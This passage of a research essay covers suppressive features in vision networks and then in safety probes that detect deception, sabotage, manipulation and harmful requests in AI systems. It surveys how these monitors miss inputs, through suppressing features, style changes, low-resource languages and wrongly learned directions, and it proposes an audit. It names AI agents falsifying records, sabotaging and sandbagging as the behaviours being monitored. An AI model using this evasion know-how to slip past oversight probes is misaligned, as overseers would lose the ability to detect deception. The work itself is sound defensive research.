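A second experiment measured the effect on the network's classifications. The researchers took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important channel for each, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the classification of 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers kept every unit's activation from rising above its original level, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of classifications and random patches changed 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore changed some classifications, but most of the 84% depended on increases in activation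 elsewhere.

Nearly every channel also had suppressors. The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. These high counts are less surprising because the definition of a suppressor also includes the negative side of an ordinary driving filter.

### A classifier that misses malignant lesions

Hesse and colleagues also showed how a suppressor can cause missed detections. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions. They exaggerated this pattern by adding a patch to every benign training image and no malignant one. The trained network relied on the patch so heavily that it missed every malignant lesion that had one.

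The usual remedy penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" score on benign images. This helped on test images without patches, but the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch. It relied less on the patch as evidence for "benign", but the patch still suppressed the "malignant" score.

The researchers then added a penalty for the patch's effect on the "malignant" score, also measured on the benign images. They call this effect a *non-target attribution* because it measures what an image contributes to the score of a class it doesn't belong to. Recognition of malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%. On test images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, matching a network trained on unbiased images.

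The researchers describe the network as largely debiased, but it still recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch. Adding a patch cut that rate by about half, so a suppressor can still work even when accuracy on ordinary images has recovered.

### Can people recognise a network unit's suppressors?

Hesse and colleagues show examples of suppressors that are easy to recognise, such as features of a Leonberger dog suppressing a channel that supports "Border collie". Gondur and colleagues came to a less encouraging conclusion about network units after showing volunteers pairs of images and asking which one would produce the larger response in a given unit. Beforehand, the volunteers saw either 36 reference images from the top of the unit's range, 36 from the bottom, 18 from each, or none.

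For models of V4 neurons, volunteers made the best predictions when they saw both the most and the least activating images. Seeing only one of the two sets helped no more than seeing no images. For units from a middle layer of ResNet-50, both sets together worked no better than the most activating images alone, and the least activating images alone gave worse results. The researchers concluded that people could not use the least activating images to predict how these units respond.

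The two groups mostly studied different depths of the network. Gondur and colleagues took the ResNet-50 units in their human test from a stage whose layers have 1,024 channels. When Hesse and colleagues repeated their patch experiment in that stage, the least activating patches lowered the activation only to 0.18, compared with 0.24 for random patches. In the last layer, the values were 0.03 and 0.16. Hesse and colleagues' clearest examples came from late in the network, where Gondur and colleagues did not run the human test.

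Rectification may also exaggerate the difference between network units and neurons. Gondur and colleagues measured the *skewness* of each unit's responses to many images. Skewness is 0 when the responses spread symmetrically and about 2 when most are low and a few are very high. The median was 0.87 for V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50, measured after the ReLU.

A ReLU can produce this difference by itself. Suppose a unit's values before the ReLU follow a normal distribution centred a quarter of a standard deviation below zero, so their skewness is 0. After the ReLU, the unit responds to 40% of images and its skewness is 2.06. A high skewness after the ReLU therefore doesn't show that the unit lacks suppressive inputs. Another network in the same paper, NASNetMobile, had a median skewness of 0.44 even after the ReLU, probably because its units have high baselines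 and rarely reach zero.

If the human test also ranked images by the output after the ReLU, many of the "least activating" images may have been tied at zero and chosen more or less at random. Repeating the test with the values before the ReLU would settle this.

Gondur and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate ResNet-50 units from 2,000 example images. The networks made much better predictions when trained on both the most and least activating images than on the most activating ones alone, whether the units were measured before or after the ReLU. This suggests that the least activating images contain useful information that the volunteers did not pick up.

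One reason may be that the least activating images often show several unrelated things. Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches for each published example. For two of the channels they also published all eight, which show several different concepts. A volunteer who sees 18 uncurated images may be looking at a mixture of suppressors. The evidence so far suggests that network units have suppressive inputs, especially in late layers, but not that people can reliably name them from the least activating images.

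### What a covariance analysis would add

A covariance analysis could show how many suppressors are in the mixture. Suppose a unit computes

z = 10 − 3y₁² − 2y₂²,

where y₁ and y₂ are two perpendicular directions in the input. Among inputs of a fixed length, the lowest response is always along y₁. Gradient descent will end there from practically any starting image, because along y₂ the response can still fall by turning towards y₁. Repeating the search a thousand times would never reveal y₂. With Gaussian inputs, the expected Hessian has eigenvalues of −6 and −4, so it shows both directions and their relative strength. (For this unit, repeating the search while excluding y₁ would also find y₂.)

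Ranking photographs can reveal more than one suppressor, but it uses only the most extreme responses. Lad and colleagues used the 15 lowest of 1.2 million responses for each neuron, while a covariance analysis or a quadratic model would use them all. None of these four studies computed a suppressive subspace, although the twins would make it fairly easy. The V1 twins take images of 93 by 93 pixels (8,649 numbers). A million noise images would be enough to reveal a suppressor that reduces the variance by about 9%, provided the neuron responds at a similar level to most of them. But the researchers trained the twins on photographs, so the twins' responses to noise may be wrong. Fitting a quadratic model with a few filters to the responses to photographs would avoid that problem.

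The search can find suppressors that covariance analysis can miss, such as the one in c − x₂² + x₂⁴/6, whose average curvature is zero, or one that random inputs almost never contain. A researcher could therefore use the least activating images to choose a small set of properties to vary, add these in random amounts to an image that activates the unit, and run the covariance analysis on the responses.

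The V1 neurons whose descriptions failed would be good ones to try this on. If many different inputs suppress them, as Lad and colleagues suggest, their twins should have more suppressive axes than the twins of neurons whose descriptions worked.

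## What this offers for safety-relevant detectors

A detector's developer wants to know which inputs keep its output low when it should be high. The most common detectors are linear probes, and covariance analysis can reveal almost nothing at the layer the probe reads. It can reveal more at earlier layers, but it also requires more resources there. Many of the misses that researchers have measured so far, however, may not involve suppression.

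### A linear probe has one suppressive direction

A linear probe computes

s = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained the deception probes that several later studies test. One of their training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive.

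The score is linear in h, so its Hessian is zero. Moving h in the direction −w lowers the score fastest, and moving it perpendicular to w has no effect. The activations that pass a threshold may have reduced variance along w, but this is the false suppressor that any single-filter unit can produce. The developer can read w from the weights without any analysis.

Many different features can still lower the score along that one direction. Suppose the threshold is 3, a harmful request adds 6 to the score, a fictional setting subtracts 2, and legal language subtracts 1.5. A harmful request that has both a fictional setting and legal language then scores 2.5 and isn't flagged. Covariance analysis would return at most one axis here, but the developer needs the list of features. With a sparse autoencoder, they can get it by taking the dot product of each latent's direction with w and looking for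 negative results.

Experiments on small networks by Samanta and colleagues suggest which features to expect on that list. In one experiment, 1,200 networks learned their own directions for features A and B. The two directions were nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 in the condition where they occurred together least often. That condition also changed how often each feature occurred, so this is not a clean test. If large models behave similarly, the features opposite a detector's target will tend to be ones that rarely occur with it in the training text.

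An input that contains both A and B may then be impossible to classify from that layer. If A and B lie in exactly opposite directions with equal strength, an input with 0.6 of A and 0.3 of B gives the same activations as one with 0.3 of A alone, so no detector that reads those activations can distinguish the two inputs.

Some probes are not linear. If the developer rescales h to a fixed length first, the score becomes w·h/|h| + b, and any large component perpendicular to w pulls the first term toward zero by increasing |h|. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes that compress the activations to 64 numbers before classifying them, so only changes within a 64-dimensional space can affect the score. Doda compared the average activations of harmful prompts that the probes missed with those of harmless prompts, and found that 96% to 98% of the squared length of the difference lay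 outside that space. For a random direction in a model of width 4,096, the figure would be 98.4%, so the probes could detect little more of the difference than they would of a random direction.

A change outside the space the probe reads can't suppress the probe. Within that space, the missed prompts differed from the caught ones mainly by having less of the usual contrast between harmful and harmless text, so they lacked much of what drives the probe, although an earlier layer may have removed it. Making the probe wider did not reliably help.

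### Suppression before the signal reaches the probe

The probe's score is a nonlinear function of the activations ten layers earlier. In between, gated neurons multiply signals and attention determines which words contribute, so one feature can reduce another before either reaches the probe.

The best-documented example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the model in which 30 million sparse features replace the MLP neurons, and traced which features raise or lower one another on a given prompt. A group they call "can't answer" features is active when the model declines to answer for lack of information. These features appear to be on by default whenever a user addresses the assistant.

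When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the "can't answer" features stayed on and the model apologised for not knowing. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers directly raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. Lowering them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

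If we treat the "can't answer" group as a detector of questions the model can't answer, its suppressor can cause a missed detection. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar to the model. Inhibiting these features made the "can't answer" features more active and, when the inhibition was strong enough, made the model decline to answer. Nobody had designed the question to fool the model. The suppressor responds to familiar names, and the model can usually, but not always, answer questions about them.

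This circuit explains only part of the behaviour. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found directions for known and unknown entities in other models. Steering along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Steering also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about an entity to the last word of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues' method keeps each prompt's attention pattern fixed, so it would not show a suppressor that works by redirecting attention.

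The "can't answer" features were easy to study because they are on by default, which gives a baseline for measuring suppression. A deception detector is normally close to its lowest level on ordinary text, so a developer looking for its suppressors has to start from inputs that it flags. The researchers found the suppressor of the "can't answer" features without covariance analysis, by comparing two prompts and following the negative connections. A method that takes more work is worth using only if it finds suppressors that such comparisons miss.

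### What the analysis costs at the width of a language model

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tests probes on Aya-Expanse-8B, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers. With D = 4,096, the earlier formula n > D/(1 − s)² gives the number of flagged inputs a covariance analysis would need. The last column assumes the detector flags one input in a thousand.

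| Dimensions | Variance along the suppressor | Flagged inputs needed | Inputs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 16,384 | 16.4 million |
| 4,096 | 0.9 | 409,600 | 410 million |
| 100 | 0.5 | 400 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 10 million |

A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 1.6 trillion operations on a 100-token passage. One data-centre GPU can realistically perform 400 trillion operations a second, so it would process 16.4 million passages in about 18 hours and 410 million in about 19 days. An AI company could easily afford either. Adding noise to inputs that the detector already flags would remove most of the factor of 1,000, and using gradients could reduce the number of samples further.

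Labelled examples are much scarcer than computing power. Balani and Panda had 200 harmful prompts, so even if a detector flagged all of them, there would be 20 times as many dimensions as samples. A developer therefore has to generate inputs automatically or reduce the number of dimensions.

### Which inputs to vary

Gaussian noise in the activations of an earlier layer satisfies Stein's identity, but most of the resulting activations don't correspond to any text. Real activations also include rare, very large values that Gaussian noise of the same variance almost never produces. The analysis could find a suppressor that no text activates and miss one that ordinary text activates strongly but rarely.

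Natural text provides realistic inputs, but the activations it produces are correlated and heavy-tailed, so a quadratic model fitted by likelihood is safer than plain covariance analysis. Correlation is also hard to distinguish from causation in natural text. Recipes seldom contain threats, so cooking terms would appear to suppress a threat detector even if adding a recipe to a threat left the detector's score unchanged.

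Many latents of a sparse autoencoder already have descriptions, which help the developer say what a suppressor is. But latents are never negative and mostly zero, so the Gaussian formulas do not apply. Negative interactions between latents are also a better guide to suppressors than negative eigenvalues, as in the language model of Pearce and colleagues. Because an autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, a suppressor may lie in the part it leaves out.

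A designed experiment avoids several of these problems. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 copies of flagged inputs and randomly switches on about six of 300 chosen properties in each, where the properties could be latents or edits to the text. Because the switches are independent, an ordinary regression of the score on them measures each property's average effect. If the rest of the variation in the score has a standard deviation of 1, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so a property that lowers the score by 0.5 would stand out. This experiment can't find a suppressor that is missing from the list of 300, but a covariance or gradient analysis of the whole layer could help find it.

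### The misses that researchers have measured

Most evaluations of detectors report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random input the detector should flag scores higher than a random one it shouldn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most of what it should flag, because developers usually set the threshold to allow very few false alarms.

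In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by tool-using AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records it should have flagged, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Many of the falsified records must therefore have scored within a narrow range near the threshold, where even a weak suppressor could cause a miss.

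Samanta and colleagues found a more extreme gap between ranking and output size in small networks with a smooth activation function instead of a ReLU. When they trained feature B's output down, its typical size fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but the feature's AUROC stayed at about 0.85. A developer who kept the old threshold would miss nearly everything, even though the AUROC had not changed. An audit should therefore count misses at the threshold the detector uses.

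Probes can also do well under strict thresholds. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more steps after the start of sabotage than language-model monitors did. Performance was still improving when the training set reached 153,000 examples, so some misses may come from too few examples.

Other misses happen because the probe has learned the wrong direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe trained with generic honest and deceptive instructions on lies that a model told under pressure. Its AUROC was 0.374, so the lies tended to score lower than honest answers. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on the same data, so the first probe's low score is better explained by its direction than by suppression. Probes trained directly on each kind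 of test data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets, so the activations usually contained the information needed to detect deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can score below chance even though the activations still contain the information. In a simple game, a language model is given a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit and the correct move are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. On conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites, its AUROC was 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

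The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. Even so, someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the word "rival" suppresses a truth detector. Jayabahu also found that two probes that were both perfect on allies could score 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. An auditor should therefore keep one detector fixed while changing the inputs, because refitting it for each condition can create differences that look like suppression.

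Changes of style cause misses as well. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed under changes of style. Training on varied styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even on unseen styles. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), detectors of manipulation by AI assistants generalized less well to unseen styles. Leaving a style out of the training data lowered the AUROC by 13.6 percentage points for one style and 19.8 for another. On an unseen type of customer situation, the AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.84 when training covered all the situations.

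Balani and Panda measured the effect of language. They trained probes for harmful requests on English and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts came from an unrelated collection of instructions, while in the hard test their wording resembled that of harmful requests. These are the results for the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
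|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Translation quality did not fully explain the drop. But an AUROC can fall because harmful requests score lower or because harmless ones score higher, and only lower scores on harmful requests cause missed detections.

Training on more languages may not solve the problem. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), retraining a probe on ten languages lowered the average AUROC on a multilingual test by 0.006, and only one of four model families improved. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong et al., 2026) reports that safety features learned in English carry over poorly when harmful prompts use local expressions from four African languages. The most likely explanation is that the model represents the harm only weakly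 in these languages. If so, the detector lacks input to drive it, and there is no suppressor to find.

Training the model further can also weaken a detector's signal. After suppressing feature B, Samanta and colleagues trained their networks only on the 15 other features. B's strength in the shared activations fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, and the AUROC of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.508. When they kept B out of the inputs during this training, its strength stayed at 0.2. B had been interfering with the other outputs, so the networks learned to shrink it. A more flexible probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.718, so a linear probe can fail even when information about the feature remains. These networks are tiny, but the result is a reason to retest a detector after any further training of the model.

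None of these evaluations shows that a suppressor caused the misses. The style tests come closest, but rewriting a text in another style can also remove what drives the detector. To rule that out, a developer has to leave the driver in place and add only the suspected suppressor, as Hesse and colleagues did by pasting patches into images. They suggest extending their methods to language models in future work.

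### A proposed audit

Nobody appears to have published a complete audit of this kind. In the closest precedent, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) wanted a deception probe trained on role-play to work in other situations. They found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. For each direction, a language model read the eight most and eight least activating examples, described both ends, and rated how well the contrast would carry over to new situations. They then trained a probe on the 19 highest-rated directions.

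On reports about insider trading, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. The best choice of directions that Yoo and Skapars found using the test data itself gave 0.929, so the descriptions closed 78% of the gap. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25% of the gap. The study shows that descriptions of both ends of a direction can help improve a detector. But Yoo and Skapars were choosing directions to keep, not looking for suppressors, and they did not test the effects of changing any direction.

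A developer could combine these methods as follows:

1. Fix the detector's weights and threshold. Collect inputs that people agree it should flag, from several sources, and set some sources aside for the final test.
2. Train a new probe at the same layer to distinguish the missed inputs from harmless ones. If it works on held-out data, retraining the detector may be enough.
3. Try the simple methods. List the latents whose directions oppose the detector's weights, and use regression to predict misses from properties such as language, length, topic and style.
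4. Estimate the suppressive directions in an earlier layer, starting from inputs that the detector flags. Check them against an analysis of shuffled scores.
5. Find the natural texts that lie furthest along each direction, in both senses, and describe what they have in common.
6. Add each described property to flagged inputs from the sources set aside in step 1. Add unrelated text of the same length to another copy of each input, and have people who can't see the scores confirm that both versions should still be flagged.

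The result is the number of inputs in each version that fall below the threshold. Suppose the suspected suppressor causes 50 misses among 500 inputs and the unrelated text causes 10, with no input missed in both versions. The difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.5, which is strong evidence of suppression. If the two counts are similar, the detector is probably sensitive to added text in general.

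Step 4 requires the most resources, and it is worth keeping only if it finds suppressors that step 3 missed. It could do so when both high and low values of a property lower the score. Suppose a detector's score on harmful requests is 4 − y², where y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold is 3. The detector misses the 32% of requests for which y is above 1 or below −1. The average of y is zero among both the misses and the catches, so a linear regression would show no effect. But the variance of y among the catches is only 0.29, and in 100 dimensions about 200 caught requests would be enough to reveal it. A regression that included squares and products could also find this suppressor, but with 100 properties it would need 5,050 extra terms.

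Once the developer confirms a suppressor, they can add flagged inputs that contain it to the training data and retrain the detector. They then have to test separately on harmful inputs with and without the suppressor, because accuracy on ordinary inputs can recover while the suppressor still works, as happened with the skin-lesion network of Hesse and colleagues. The audit covers only suppressors that occur in ordinary use, so it can miss those that people use to suppress the detector on purpose.
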